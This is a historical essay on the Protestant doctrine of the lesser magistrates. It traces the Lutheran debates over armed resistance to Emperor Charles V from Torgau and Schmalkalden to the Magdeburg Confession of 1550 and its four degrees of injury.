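# The Doctrine of the Lesser Magistrates: Resistance to Tyranny through Constituted Authorities

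## Who may resist a tyrant: the doctrine and its background

The doctrine of the lesser magistrates is a Protestant political teaching about who may take up arms against a tyrannical ruler. In the sixteenth century, a magistrate was anyone who held public office with power to command and punish, from the emperor down to a town councillor. A lesser (or inferior) magistrate ranked below the highest ruler of the realm, such as a prince of the Holy Roman Empire, a city council, or a provincial governor. The doctrine holds that such an official may oppose his superior by force when the superior uses his power against the people he ought to protect. Private persons, meaning everyone without public office, may not start the fight. German Lutherans developed the idea in the 1530s and 1540s, during their conflict with the Catholic emperor Charles V, and French Calvinists, the Huguenots, built it into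 a general theory of government in the 1570s.

In 1550, the Lutheran pastors of Magdeburg wrote that when a superior persecutes his subjects, "the inferior magistrate ought by God's mandate to resist him." The Gospel Coalition's *Resisting the Powers That Be*, an essay on how Protestants came to justify resistance, opens with this summary. Writers differed over the details, but their reasoning was roughly as follows.

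1. God gives rulers authority for a purpose: to protect the innocent, to punish wrongdoers and, as most of these writers added, to uphold true religion.
2. The highest ruler does not hold all of that authority. Each lesser magistrate has a share of it and people of his own to protect, and his duty to them continues when his superior neglects or attacks them.
3. A superior who uses his power against its purpose steps outside his office. His commands then carry no more authority than a private man's.
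4. The lesser magistrate may therefore defend those in his care against his superior, by arms if milder means fail. Many writers held that he must.
5. Private persons have no share in the power of the sword. They may refuse a wicked command, flee, or suffer the penalty.

Other Protestant arguments for resistance did not rely on lesser officials. The Gospel Coalition essay sorts the arguments by the kind of law they appealed to. Some writers appealed to divine law and the example of Jehu, who overthrew the idolatrous house of Ahab in the Old Testament. Others appealed to natural law and the right of self-defence. The essay puts the lesser magistrate under human law because his claim depends on a constitution in which several authorities share power. The writings themselves do not always keep these categories separate. The Magdeburg pastors invoked nature, divine law and true religion in a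 single sentence, and Benert (1967), in *Inferior Magistrates in Sixteenth-Century Political and Legal Thought*, found a number of Lutherans arguing that the legal grounds for resistance agreed with Scripture and natural law.

### Romans 13

Nearly every argument against resistance started from Romans 13:1–5, where the apostle Paul tells the Christians of Rome that everyone must be subject to the governing authorities, because all authority comes from God. Paul warns that whoever resists them resists what God has ordained and will incur judgment. He describes the ruler as God's servant for the good of his subjects and a terror to those who do wrong, who does not bear the sword for nothing. He concludes that Christians must submit out of conscience as well as fear of punishment.

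The Heidelberg theologian Pareus, in *A Translation of the Aphorisms of David Pareus*, drew six reasons for obedience from Paul's words: God commands it; resisting the magistrate means resisting God; disobedience brings punishment; obedience brings benefit; disobedience wounds the conscience; and people who owe a ruler taxes owe him obedience too. The reasons based on punishment and benefit look weak under a ruler who punishes the good, but those based on God's command and conscience do not depend on how the ruler behaves. So Pareus wanted Christians to honour even Nero, for the sake of his office.

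The reformers could hardly minimize Romans 13, because they had relied on it themselves. In *On Secular Authority* (1523), Luther used it and a similar passage in 1 Peter to prove that secular law and the sword exist by God's will. The reformers also used it against popes who claimed to judge kings and against radicals who denied that Christians needed rulers. Foster (2017) studied how readers in England understood Romans 13 between about 1530 and 1603, and found that Paul's commands appeared throughout political and religious argument.

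Lutherans who opposed resistance also worried about order. Benert reports that many of them pictured a chain of authority that ran from God through the emperor, the princes and the nobles down to fathers and husbands. They reasoned that an emperor who behaves badly keeps his authority, just as a father who behaves badly keeps his authority over his children. They also reasoned that if a prince may throw off the emperor, the prince's own subjects may throw off the prince. Benert calls this a "domino-theory" of disobedience.

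Defenders of resistance had two main answers to Paul's command in Romans 13 to obey the authorities (Littlejohn 2010). The first was that God ordains the lesser magistrates as well. Paul writes of "authorities" in the plural, and even Pareus took him to mean both lower and higher magistrates. On this reading, a prince who shields his people from the emperor is one of these authorities and is doing the work Paul assigns to them. The second answer separated the office from the person who holds it. It held that Christians owe obedience to the office, and that a ruler who commands wickedness is acting outside it. Johann Müller, the city advocate of Nuremberg, rejected this second argument in 1531. He answered that office and holder are joined like soul and body in a living man. A judge who gives an unjust verdict is still a judge, he argued, and David remained king after committing murder and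 adultery.

Littlejohn thinks the argument from the distinction between office and person is more revolutionary than the argument from several ordained powers, with good reason. Saying that the tyrant has become a private man doesn't explain why only a prince or a city council may fight him. The argument from several ordained powers does explain this, provided that the lesser magistrate's power is his own.

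### Disobedience, resistance and deposition

Much of the dispute concerned three easily confused acts. Disobedience means refusing a command and accepting the penalty without using force. Beza, in *The Right of Magistrates Over Their Subjects* (1574), gave the example of the Roman jurist Papinian, who let the emperor Caracalla kill him rather than justify the emperor's murder of his own brother. Almost nobody denied that a Christian might do the same. Resistance means opposing a ruler's acts by force. In 1464 a group of French nobles formed the League of the Public Weal and raised an army against Louis XI, claiming they meant to make him govern better for the common good. Deposition means removing a ruler from office, as four of the seven German electors did to King Wenceslaus in 1400.

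These do not run in order from easiest to hardest to justify. In 1530 Luther told the Elector of Saxony that he must not fight the emperor, yet in the same letter he allowed that the Empire and the electors could remove an emperor by common consent. War against a reigning emperor would undermine the principle of obedience, which a legal deposition would leave intact. That year his colleague Philip Melanchthon argued that the texts the lawyers cited let a subject refuse to obey but not take up arms.

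Writers also distinguished two kinds of tyrant, usually in the form set out by the fourteenth-century Italian jurist Bartolus of Sassoferrato. A tyrant without title never had a right to rule. The standard biblical example is Athaliah, who seized the throne of Judah by killing the royal heirs. Many resistance writers let even a private person fight such a ruler, since a usurper holds no office for Romans 13 to protect. A tyrant by practice is a lawful ruler who governs tyrannically, and resistance to him was harder to justify. King Saul hunted David without cause, but when David had the chance to kill him, he refused to harm "the Lord's anointed". Pareus concluded from this that no private person may attack a tyrant, except in legitimate defence, but he added that God may punish tyrants through "the ordinary power of each kingdom", a phrase that can include lesser magistrates.

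### The offices of the Empire and of France

Who counted as a lesser magistrate depended on the constitution, and the two realms where the doctrine took shape had very different ones.

The Holy Roman Empire covered most of German-speaking Europe. Its emperor was chosen by seven electors: the archbishops of Mainz, Trier and Cologne, the king of Bohemia, the count palatine of the Rhine, the duke of Saxony and the margrave of Brandenburg. Charles V, whom they elected in 1519, had to swear, among other things, that he would condemn no member of the Empire without a hearing and make no new laws without the consent of the Estates. Dozens of other princes ranked below the electors. Some were bishops and most were hereditary lords, and they ran their own courts and profited from their own tolls and mines. The free cities, such as Nuremberg and Strasbourg, had elected councils and no lord except the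 emperor. Electors, princes and cities sat together in the imperial diet, and Lutheran writers counted all of them as lesser magistrates.

The king of France inherited his crown. The princes of the blood, men of the royal house in the male line, ranked nearest to him and expected a leading part in government when the king was a child. The parlements were high courts of law that registered the king's edicts and could refuse to do so, so the jurist Claude de Seyssel, writing in 1519, counted justice among three "bridles" on the monarchy. The Estates General brought together clergy, nobility and towns, but usually only when the king summoned them. Provincial governors, royal judges and town officers ranked below these, and many of them owed their posts to the king.

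A German prince had a far stronger case than a French official. Benert observes that nobody quite succeeded in presenting the princes as mere inferior magistrates, because they behaved much like independent rulers. The French magistrate fitted the description well enough, but he struggled to explain how he could use the king's commission to resist the king.

### What the reformers inherited

Roman law supplied the maxim *vim vi repellere licet*, "it is permitted to repel force with force". In 1547 Basilius Monner, a jurist in the service of Saxony, collected several such texts, including one that let a landowner kill a man who came at night to lay waste his fields. Lawyers paired the maxim with a rule about unjust judges, which mattered a good deal in the Lutheran debate. Self-defence had two defects as a basis for the doctrine. First, medieval lawyers disagreed over whether it applied against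 magistrates. The gloss on the Roman text ruled this out, while Bartolus allowed people to resist a judge who injured them violently and without due process. Second, the right belonged to every human being, so an argument based on it justified resistance by ordinary subjects as well as by princes.

Feudal custom came closer to what the reformers needed. Lord and vassal owed each other faith, and a vassal whose lord broke it could formally renounce his oath and make war on him. Monner applied this right to cases where obedience would endanger the vassal, his father or his fatherland. Only people of some rank held such rights. But a vassal who renounced his lord acted on his own behalf, whereas the lesser magistrate was supposed to act for other people.

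Medieval theologians had already treated resistance as a public act. Thomas Aquinas held that a people should proceed against a tyrant by public authority, not through the presumption of a few private men. He and his successors were vague about who should act. John of Paris named the barons and peers of the realm, and others wrote simply of great men.

Some ancient offices seemed well suited to restraining a tyrant. Sparta elected five ephors every year, who could try and punish its kings. Cicero compared them to the tribunes of Rome, who protected the common people against the consuls. Aristotle wrote that when King Theopompus's wife complained that the ephors would leave his sons with less power, he answered that their power would last longer. Later writers liked the story. The Justice of Aragon was a judge with wide powers over the king, and in 1436 a former Justice claimed that the office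 had been modeled on the ephors in the eighth century, but this was legend. In 1536 John Calvin mentioned the ephors in a few lines that later resistance writers read very closely.

### The fear of popular revolt

The insistence on officials also had recent causes. In 1524 and 1525 peasants and townsmen across southern and central Germany rose against their lords, many of them quoting Scripture in support of their demands. The princes crushed them, and some estimates put the dead as high as 100,000. Luther had warned in 1522 that a rising by "Herr Omnes" (Mr Everybody) would hurt the innocent more than the guilty, and he now urged the princes on. In 1531 Müller argued that if subjects were allowed to resist the emperor, they could equally resist the council of Nuremberg, and he told his readers to take the peasants' rising as a great warning.

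Catholics were ready to blame the reformers for such revolts, so Lutherans had good reason to show that they supported civil government. They condemned the Anabaptists, radicals who baptised adults and often held that no Christian could serve as a magistrate. The Catholic reply of 1530 to the Augsburg Confession, the Lutherans' statement of faith, praised this condemnation in a passage on civil government. Project Wittenberg reproduces the passage, which uses Romans 13 as its proof text.

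In February 1534, Anabaptists took control of the city of Münster in Westphalia. They drove out opponents, held goods in common and introduced polygamy, and their leader John of Leiden had himself proclaimed king before the bishop's army retook the city in June 1535. Decades later, Pareus still cited Münster as a warning against imposing the law of Moses on Christian states. The episode is somewhat awkward for defenders of the doctrine because the Anabaptists had won the city council by election, so the men who first held Münster against its bishop were lesser magistrates of a sort. A defender could reply that they soon abolished the council and broke the law of God, but then the right to resist depends partly on the justice of the cause as well as on holding office.

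The rule against resistance by private persons did not always hold either. Luther himself remarked at table in 1539 that when no magistrate is available, the common people are the magistrate. He was thinking of emergencies, but a tyrant's victims could easily believe they were facing one.

### Where the authority comes from

Resistance writers liked to retell an anecdote in which the emperor Trajan hands a new commander his sword and tells him to use it for Trajan if he rules well and against him if he rules badly. The story is a poor precedent for defying an emperor who has given no such permission. Most lawyers of the period held that lesser officials received the power of the sword from the emperor, and a man cannot easily claim more power than his superior has given him. Scripture did not settle the question either, since Paul derives every authority from God, but Peter, in the companion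 passage, describes governors as men whom the emperor sends.

So the second step of the argument, that the lesser magistrate has his own share of authority, needed a source for that authority other than the ruler he resists. Benert finds the main division in how writers identified this source. The Lutherans said that princes and cities hold the sword directly from God. Calvinist writers after Calvin came to say that magistrates act for the community, so an official could resist even the king who had appointed him. Both answers made the ban on private resistance harder to defend. Fathers might claim the same right as princes, since God also gives them authority over their households, and a people that can empower its officials might ask what it should do when all of them side with the tyrant.

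## The Lutheran princes and the Emperor, 1529–1547

In April 1529 the Catholic majority at the imperial diet of Speyer voted to end the toleration that Lutheran princes and cities had enjoyed since 1526. The Lutherans protested, which gave Protestants their name, and appealed the decision to a general council of the Church. Philip, the landgrave of Hesse, also wanted a military league that would fight Emperor Charles V if he tried to restore Catholicism by force. The league would be weak without John, the Elector of Saxony. John asked the theologians at his university in Wittenberg, including Luther and Melanchthon, whether a Christian prince was permitted to fight the emperor.

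They told him he was not permitted to. Luther had never expected princes to carry out every order. In 1523 he blamed them for publishing the Edict of Worms, the 1521 decree that outlawed him, and thought they should have disobeyed it. But he believed that a prince who disobeyed had to accept the consequences, as a peasant did. According to Benert, Luther held in 1530 that John had no more right to protect his subjects against the emperor than the mayor of Torgau, a town in John's lands, had to protect the townsmen against John.

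In his letter of March 1530, Luther argued that sin does not cancel a ruler's authority but punishment does, so Charles remained emperor until the Empire and the electors deposed him. A prince who fought him would also be acting as judge in his own case. Melanchthon concluded in the same month that if the emperor wanted to reorganise the churches, he should be allowed to, and that those who wished to confess the Gospel should do so as private persons and suffer for it if necessary. On this view, a prince who was not an elector could do almost nothing about a tyrant that his subjects could not also do.

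### Princes as powers in their own right

Philip argued the opposite in letters to Margrave George of Brandenburg-Ansbach, another Lutheran prince, and then to Luther in October 1530. Martin Bucer, the reformer of Strasbourg, developed a fuller theory in his commentary on the Gospels (1530) and his *Dialogues* (1535). Their combined argument runs as follows.

1. God ordains every magistrate who bears the sword, whatever his rank.
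2. He gives the sword for the protection of particular people. The people of Hesse stand directly under their landgrave, who answers to God for their safety. Philip denied that the emperor had any right to lay a hand on them.
3. The emperor holds an elected office on sworn terms, and the Estates swear loyalty to the Empire as well as to him.
4. An emperor who attacks the Estates or God's word breaks those terms. Philip wrote that such a man is "no longer emperor", because he has deserted God, who gave him his power.
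5. The princes may then defend their people by arms, and they remain loyal to the Empire while they do it.

Philip argued that what Paul required of governors in Romans 13 did not settle what a hereditary German prince might do. He said the governors of Paul's day were simple prefects whom Rome could dismiss at will, and who had no subjects of their own and dealt only with secular business.

Bucer tried to define which officials the argument covered. Roman lawyers used the term *merum imperium* for the highest grade of jurisdiction, which included the power to judge capital crimes. Bucer counted the power to make statutes as part of it. He argued that anyone who held this power had to protect the people in his charge, even against the superior who had given it to him. One speaker in the *Dialogues* raises the lawyers' usual objection, that these powers come through the emperor. Bucer replied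 that the sword comes ultimately from God, so its bearer owes more to God than to a superior who is only God's servant. Benert calls this ground "extra-legal", and it would hardly have satisfied a lawyer who wanted to know what the emperor had granted. Bucer also argued, more boldly, that God had distributed power among many people because this suited human affairs best, so anyone who tried to gather it into one man's hands was himself resisting God's ordinance.

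Under this argument, Bucer allowed ordinary subjects only to call on God and urge their rulers to do their duty. He also held that only authorities who could pass general laws without a superior's consent were responsible for true religion, which would exclude the mayor of Torgau. The argument that princes could resist an Emperor who broke his terms could more easily be turned against the princes themselves, because a prince might also have sworn to respect his subjects' liberties. One Lutheran jurist accepted that a prince's vassals kept their old right to resist their lord, but denied that right to everyone else.

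### The judge who exceeds his office

The Elector's own lawyers argued instead from the private law on self-defence and unjust judges. Raley (2022), in *Martin Luther on the Legitimacy of Resisting the Emperor*, dates their written opinion to shortly before 26 October 1530. Benert discusses a tract in which Wittenberg jurists make the same argument, based on a letter by the twelfth-century pope Alexander III on when people may resist a judge.

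1. A judge has power only within his jurisdiction, and an appeal to a higher court takes the case out of his hands.
2. Suppose he enforces his sentence in spite of the appeal, or inflicts an injury that is notorious, meaning plain to everyone, and that no later judgment could repair. He is then acting as a private person.
3. Anyone may repel a private person's violence by force.
4. The Lutherans appealed to a general council in 1529, so their case is no longer before the emperor. He has no jurisdiction over matters of faith in any event.
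5. If he makes war on them over religion, he is a private attacker and they may fight him off.

The jurists extended rules about misbehaving judges to the emperor, a judge with no earthly superior to correct him. They did not need to show that Charles was a tyrant or had forfeited his crown, and he could remain emperor for every other purpose. But their citations gave the argument weaker support than their number suggests. Benert found that none of the Roman laws they used specifically allowed resistance to the emperor, and that the canon law was chiefly useful against lesser church officials.

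The argument also had the usual defect of appeals to self-defence, in that it covered private persons as well as princes. Johann Wicks, a jurist of Bremen who argued along these lines in 1531, cited a Roman law that allowed private persons to resist officials who broke the law, and he urged the peasants to help the princes. Melanchthon, after he had come to accept resistance, compared it to a man injuring his prince while protecting his wife from the prince's assault, a comparison that justifies resistance by private persons as much as by princes.

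Lutherans tried to limit private resistance by saying that each person should resist "according to his estate". In a tract of 1547, heads of households were to protect their wives and children, while the prince was to protect himself and his subjects. This formula restricted whom a man could defend, but a householder whose family was under attack still didn't need a magistrate to lead him.

### Torgau and the *Warning*

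By the autumn of 1530 war seemed likely. Charles had come to Germany for the diet of Augsburg, where he rejected the Augsburg Confession. The diet issued its closing decree on 19 November. *The Reformation Defined*, published by German History in Documents and Images, takes the decree as proof that Charles and the Catholic princes understood the quarrel to be about church authority and property as well as doctrine.

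The Saxon jurists and theologians met at Torgau from 26 to 28 October, before the decree appeared. Luther, Melanchthon and their colleagues gave way, on a narrow ground. They had always taught, they wrote, that secular laws should stand for whatever those laws allow, because the Gospel does not teach against them. If the law permitted resistance in such a case, they could not oppose it from Scripture. They excused their earlier advice by saying they had not known that the rulers' own law gave this right. They added that in such dangerous times other matters might arise in which people would have to defend themselves from duty of conscience as well as by law. (The seventeenth-century collection that Benert used dates this statement to 1531, but it is the declaration from Torgau.)

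The theologians conceded that Christians may use whatever right of resistance the law gives them. They did not say that God commands resistance, and they left the lawyers to determine what the law said. Luther disliked this result, as his letters of the following months show. In February 1531 he wrote to Lazarus Spengler, the secretary of Nuremberg's council, that he still rejected the maxim about meeting force with force. He was less certain about the rule on notorious injury. If the emperor had bound himself to it, Luther thought, resisting him might be rendering to Caesar what is Caesar's. In March he wrote that a Christian could resist as a citizen, under temporal law, but that he, as a theologian, could not even advise it.

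Luther was more forceful in print. In the *Warning to His Dear German People* (1531) he accused Charles of acting against "his own imperial law, oath, duty, seal and letter" as well as against God. He told his readers to refuse if the emperor summoned them to fight the Lutherans, but he did not call for war. He said that if the Catholics attacked, he would not let anyone call those who defended themselves rebels, and he referred readers to the jurists for the legal grounds. Luther had always allowed subjects to disobey such a summons, but he now also told them that the men on the other side would be acting in self-defence.

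In February 1531 the princes and cities formed their league at Schmalkalden in Thuringia, with Saxony and Hesse at its head.

### The objections of Brenz and the Nurembergers

Many Lutherans thought it was wrong to resist the emperor. Johannes Brenz, the reformer of Schwäbisch Hall, advised Margrave George against it in 1529. He believed that Charles was the head of the fourth and last great empire in the prophecies of Daniel, which placed him above ordinary rulers. He also argued that the princes and cities had no more right to resist the emperor than their own subjects had to resist them. If a prince rejected his peasants' reasons for revolt, he could not use the same reasons against Charles, and if he accepted them, princely government would end.

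The objection was influential in Nuremberg, whose council governed a large territory. Johann Müller, the city's advocate, agreed with much of the jurists' argument. He granted that a man may act as judge in his own case when the injury is notorious, even if the emperor has inflicted it. But he denied that this covered the emperor's commands against the Christian faith. In that case, he argued, a Christian had to suffer, and a war in defence of the Gospel might harm it more than anything Charles could do. Müller also doubted that any government could survive the rule the jurists proposed, because authorities often make mistakes and each one would entitle subjects to use force.

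Spengler agreed in 1531 that an emperor who mistreats the Empire and breaks his promises deserves to lose his office, but he held that the Estates with the right of election should summon him, hear him, depose him and choose another. Using force instead, he warned, would undermine obedience in the Empire. An anonymous tract of the same year made Brenz's demand for consistency more precise. The princes cited their hereditary lands as a sign that they were more than subjects, but some of their own subjects also owned hereditary land, and nobody thought this entitled them to rebel.

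Supporters answered that a prince's relation to the emperor differs from a peasant's relation to his prince. In 1529 a theologian argued that princes are rulers first and subjects second, because their duties to their people outweigh their duties to the emperor. He cited a fourteenth-century jurist, Lupold of Bebenburg, who had said that western kings could exercise imperial power within their own realms, and he apparently meant readers to apply this to German princes. Luther moved some way towards this view. In 1531 he still called princes private persons in relation to the emperor, but he said they were subject to him only to a certain extent, because they shared so many of his rights. In 1548 the court preacher of Saxony added that the Empire resembled a city whose mayor governs alongside a council, but that a principality did not.

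Nuremberg's leaders also heard the opposing case from one of their own theologians, probably Andreas Osiander. He argued that Paul meant only that people without power should obey those who have it, not that one power should be subject to another. On this reading, a lower authority must oppose a higher one that misuses its office, and may even take away its sword.

These replies answer Brenz's objection, but only because the princes were close to being independent rulers. They offer nothing to a town council or judge inside a principality. The argument from self-defence remains open to the objection because it extends to everyone. Nuremberg was not persuaded, and neither the city nor Margrave George joined the League.

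### The beerwolf

War did not come in 1531. Mackinnon's *Luther and the Reformation* (1930) credits the League with forcing Charles to play for time for the next fifteen years, though he also had to fight the French and the Turks. Early in 1539 both sides were arming again, and Luther returned to the subject of resistance with arguments that went well beyond those made at Torgau.

Some of Luther's arguments concerned the constitution. He now said that an elector is not a private person in relation to the emperor, because the seven electors are parts of the emperor's own authority and equal him in power, though not in dignity. He joked at table that the jurists had dealt Charles a bad hand, because the princes possessed the sword and the emperor had only a claim to it. He also compared the emperor to a mayor, who cannot govern without his council, whereas nine years earlier he had compared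 the Elector of Saxony to the mayor of Torgau.

Luther went further in theses for a disputation at Wittenberg in May 1539. He argued that God governs human life through three orders, the church, the state and the household, and that the pope belonged to none of them and was the enemy of all three. He called the pope a *Beerwolf*, the werewolf of German folk tales. He held that people must put up with an ordinary tyrant, who breaks laws but still holds an office, whereas a beerwolf destroys the moral order that makes law possible. Villagers may kill such a beast without waiting for a judge's permission, and they may also fight anyone who tries to protect it. If Charles went to war for the pope, he would therefore be fighting as the beast's hired soldier, and people could resist him even though he was emperor.

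This argument supports resistance by everyone, with or without a prince to lead it. It avoids Brenz's objection because it concerns an enemy outside all lawful government rather than a bad ruler within it. The argument is dangerous because someone must decide who is a beerwolf. Luther had one particular monster in mind, whom he identified with the Antichrist, but a peasant could apply the description to a cruel landlord. The pastors of Magdeburg used the beerwolf again in 1550 and gave it a more definite place in the case for resistance by lesser magistrates.

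### Did Luther change his principles?

People were arguing about whether Luther had supported resistance soon after his death. In 1552 Matthias Ratzenberger, physician to the Saxon court, complained that Melanchthon and others had misquoted Luther to make him a supporter of resistance. Cargill Thompson (2016) recounts in *Luther and the right of resistance to the emperor* that German scholars have debated the question since the First World War, when Karl Müller published the first detailed study of how Luther's views developed.

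Raley thinks Luther's basic position never changed. Luther insisted on obedience to legitimate authority from the 1520s until his death, but in the 1530s he accepted reasons for thinking that Charles's authority was no longer legitimate. The historian Eike Wolgast, whom Raley cites, describes Torgau as a reluctant submission to the jurists and says that Luther never truly accepted the constitutional argument. Kiilunen (2016) stresses the politics in *Kuinka Lutherin kanta esivallan vastustamiseen muuttui*, a Finnish study of how Luther's position changed. In this account, Luther never set out to write a complete doctrine of secular authority, and the princes persuaded him that a passage of Roman law obliged them to resist.

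Benert sees a larger change in Luther's position. In 1531 Luther said that as a theologian he could not even recommend resistance. By 1539, Benert points out, Luther was saying that Christ had forbidden only private revenge, and that resistance to an emperor who seized his subjects' property rested on "pure Christian doctrine" as well as on the jurists' advice.

The case that Luther merely deferred is strong for 1530 and 1531, since he said almost exactly that in his letters, but it is much weaker for 1539. Raley is right that Luther kept telling people to obey legitimate rulers. But in March 1530 Luther had also said that an emperor remains emperor, however badly he behaves, until the electors depose him. Nobody had deposed Charles by 1539, yet Luther was ready to treat him as a robber's soldier if he attacked. Luther had kept the rule about obedience but given up his earlier account of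 who decides when it no longer applies, the question on which resistance theories mostly differ.

### The war of 1546–1547

Luther died in February 1546. That summer Charles was free to act. According to the life of Luther on Religion Online, he had beaten the French for the moment, contained the Turks and could join forces with the pope. On 20 July he placed Philip of Hesse and John Frederick, who had succeeded his father John as Elector of Saxony, under the imperial ban, making them outlaws. The Lutherans replied that he had sworn to condemn no member of the Empire without a hearing.

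Charles presented the war as the punishment of two disobedient princes, who among other things had seized the duchy of Brunswick in 1542, and denied that he was attacking anyone's religion. This exploited the weakest part of the jurists' argument, since punishing breaches of the peace lay well within an emperor's jurisdiction. Lutheran writers insisted that religion was the real cause, and they began to loosen the restrictions on who might fight. The theologians of Wittenberg wrote that resisting the emperor was like driving off a gang of murderers, whoever led it. Johannes Bugenhagen, the town's pastor, called on churches, young people, women and girls to join the struggle.

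The lesser magistrates were divided. Duke Maurice of Saxony, John Frederick's cousin and a Lutheran, fought for the emperor in return for the promise of the electoral title. Philip's and Bucer's arguments did not cover the case of two princes, each with his authority from God, who disagreed about whether the emperor was a tyrant. On 24 April 1547 Charles defeated the Saxon army at Mühlberg on the Elbe and captured John Frederick. Philip surrendered in June. The emperor kept both men prisoner for five years and gave Maurice the electorate.

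## Magdeburg's refusal of the Emperor's religious settlement, 1550–1551

Magdeburg, a walled trading city on the Elbe, refused to submit to Charles V after Mühlberg, and he placed it under the imperial ban in July 1547. Its council governed much as a free city's council did, but the Catholic archbishop of Magdeburg claimed to be its lord, and during the war the council had taken over his cathedral clergy's property. Charles therefore had political charges against the city about ten months before he issued the religious settlement that its pastors gave as their reason for resisting.

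Charles V issued the settlement at the Diet of Augsburg on 15 May 1548. It became known as the Augsburg Interim because he intended it to last only until a general council of the Church had decided the disputed questions. Lutherans had to bring back the Mass, the seven Catholic sacraments, the old fasts and the authority of the bishops, though for the time being their priests could stay married and their congregations could receive the wine at communion. Catholics did not have to change anything. Kearney (2016), in *Introduction to the Magdeburg Confession with an Appeal to The LC-MS*, describes the chief demand as the renunciation of justification by faith alone, Luther's teaching that God accepts sinners because they trust in Christ, not for anything they do. The Interim's wording was more evasive, but many Lutherans read it the same way.

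Charles had troops in southern Germany and could enforce the Interim there. He replaced the city councils of Augsburg and Ulm. Three theologians who had argued about resistance in the 1530s lost their posts: Brenz fled from Schwäbisch Hall, Osiander left Nuremberg, and Bucer went to England. The north was harder to control, and Hamburg, Lübeck and Bremen also rejected the Interim. *The Confession*, a page on the website that sells Matthew Colvin's English translation of the Magdeburg Confession, exaggerates in saying that all of Protestant Germany conformed except Magdeburg.

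Maurice, the new Elector of Saxony, looked for a compromise. In late 1548 Melanchthon and his colleagues helped draft a proposal for him that kept the Lutheran teaching on justification but accepted many Catholic ceremonies as *adiaphora*, indifferent things that God neither commands nor forbids. Other Lutherans replied that a ceremony stops being indifferent when an emperor imposes it by force. Several outspoken critics of the proposal settled in Magdeburg, according to *Magdeburg as a Bridge from Reformation to Orthodoxy*. One was Matthias Flacius, who had taught Hebrew at Wittenberg. The city's printers published more than a hundred pamphlets defending its stand.

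### The pastors and their Confession

The most important of these, dated 13 April 1550, appeared in the names of nine of the city's clergy. The printer Lotter issued it in Latin as *Confessio et apologia pastorum et reliquorum ministrorum Ecclesiae Magdeburgensis* and in German under a title that begins "Confession, Instruction and Admonition". It has three parts: a restatement of Lutheran doctrine, a defence of resistance by lesser magistrates, and an appeal to other Christians not to help the Emperor or stand by while he attacked.

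Kearney reports that people usually attribute the Confession to Nikolaus von Amsdorf, an old friend of Luther's who had lost his bishopric in the war. Some historians think Nikolaus Gallus, one of the city's pastors, wrote more of it than Amsdorf did. Flacius did not sign, and Kearney suggests that he may have wanted a stronger statement on original sin. A simpler explanation is that only pastors signed, and he was not one.

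The pastors admitted they would rather have kept this teaching quiet, because others might use it as an excuse to take up arms too early. They also denied that a difference of religion made Charles a tyrant. They told him that they owed him obedience as God's minister, and that Lutherans would be his best citizens if he allowed them what he allowed Jews and Muslims. The pastors objected to the use of force against true worship, but they could still accept a Catholic emperor. They were hardly asking for general toleration, since the same work condemns Anabaptists and several other groups.

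They also answered the charge that Charles was only punishing a disobedient city. According to the preface, the city's enemies themselves said they were attacking what remained of the Augsburg Confession there.

### A terror to good works

The pastors made Romans 13 their main argument, whereas earlier defenders of resistance had treated it as an objection to answer. Muehlenberg (2024) quotes the central passage at length in *The Magdeburg Confession and Resistance Theory*.

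1. Paul defines the magistrate as God's ordinance, who honours good works and is a terror to evil ones.
2. When a ruler begins to punish good works and honour evil ones, he is no longer God's ordinance in doing so. He is "the ordinance of the devil."
3. Paul forbids people to resist the ordinance of God. A man who resists these works is resisting something else, so Paul's warning does not apply to him.
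4. He must still resist "in his own station, as a matter of his calling."
5. A lesser magistrate's calling is to protect the good and punish the wicked. He therefore has to do this even when the wrongdoer is his superior.

In the second step, the ruler loses God's authority only for acts that reverse the purpose of his office. Charles could still collect taxes and judge lawsuits as emperor while the people of Magdeburg fired on his troops. The argument therefore justifies resistance but not deposition. Because it requires a calling, it also explains why an official should lead, which the Saxon jurists' argument of 1530 does not.

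If a superior dismissed an official who refused to join in the crime and appointed someone more willing, they counted this as a further sign that the superior was serving the devil. This was a practical concern, since Charles had replaced whole councils in Augsburg and Ulm two years earlier. If a tyrant could end a magistrate's duty by dismissing him, no appointed official could ever resist.

The pastors also cited Christ's instruction to give Caesar what is Caesar's and God what is God's. They inferred that nobody may give Caesar what is God's, and that Caesar may not take what belongs to other people, such as their lives, their property or the chastity of their wives and daughters. They then argued that if God wanted tyrants to be inviolable, he would be protecting evil works by his own command and contradicting himself. They wrote that God ordinarily punishes the wicked through magistrates,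 who may be superior, equal or inferior in rank to those they punish.

Few of the historical examples they gave show an inferior official resisting on the authority of his office alone. King Asa removed his idolatrous mother from her position at court, but he was her superior. Constantine fought Licinius, his fellow emperor and equal. The soldiers who saved Jonathan from his father Saul acted as a crowd, and Ambrose, who rebuked the emperor Theodosius, was a bishop. Jehu, an army commander who overthrew his king, fits better, but a prophet had anointed him to do it. The examples do show that God has punished rulers through other people.

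### The four degrees of injury

Every ruler sometimes wrongs the innocent, so the argument from Romans 13 would on its own justify constant warfare. The pastors limited it by dividing the injuries that superiors commit into four degrees. The descriptions of the first three below follow Kearney's summary, with an example from another summary under the third. The quotations under the fourth come from Colvin's translation.

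1. **Personal vice.** A ruler does harm through his own failings, such as adultery. The pastors compared him to Noah, who lay drunk and naked in his tent until two of his sons covered him. A lesser magistrate may respectfully urge his superior to live better. Beyond that, he must bear the injury and cover his superior's shame.
2. **Unjust violence against particular people.** A ruler turns the sword on one person or a small group, for instance by threatening a man's life or his wife and children. A lesser magistrate may defend the victims if his conscience requires it. But the pastors urged him to suffer, even to death, and leave vengeance to God if he could do so without sin.
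3. **Compulsion to sin.** A superior orders a lesser magistrate to do wrong himself. Jones, in *The Magdeburg Confession*, gives the pastors' example of the Hebrew midwives, who defied Pharaoh's order to kill newborn boys. The official must not commit the sin. If he goes further and resists, he must be sure that he has judged the case correctly and that his resistance does not lead to new sins, or he may become a tyrant himself.
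4. **An attack on right itself.** A ruler goes beyond wronging people and tries to abolish the law that protects them, in "a deliberate and persistent attempt to destroy good works for all posterity." The pastors imagined an emperor who abolished marriage, ordered that all wives and daughters be prostituted, and killed anyone who refused. Lesser magistrates must resist such a ruler by force, and the duty extends to "the lowest of the lowest magistrates with whatever power they have."

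The pastors thought the Interim was worse than the imaginary law on marriage, because it forced souls into prostitution. To them, an emperor who imposed it was the beerwolf of Luther's theses of 1539. They ranked the beerwolf's tyranny as the worst of four kinds of injury and made officials responsible for stopping it. The three lesser kinds called for more restraint.

The scale is a good answer to Müller of Nuremberg's fear that every mistake by a ruler would entitle subjects to use force. A ruler's vices give no right to resist, and isolated cruelty gives at most a permission that the pastors advised against using. A wicked command requires disobedience first of all, as when the midwives lied to Pharaoh without fighting him.

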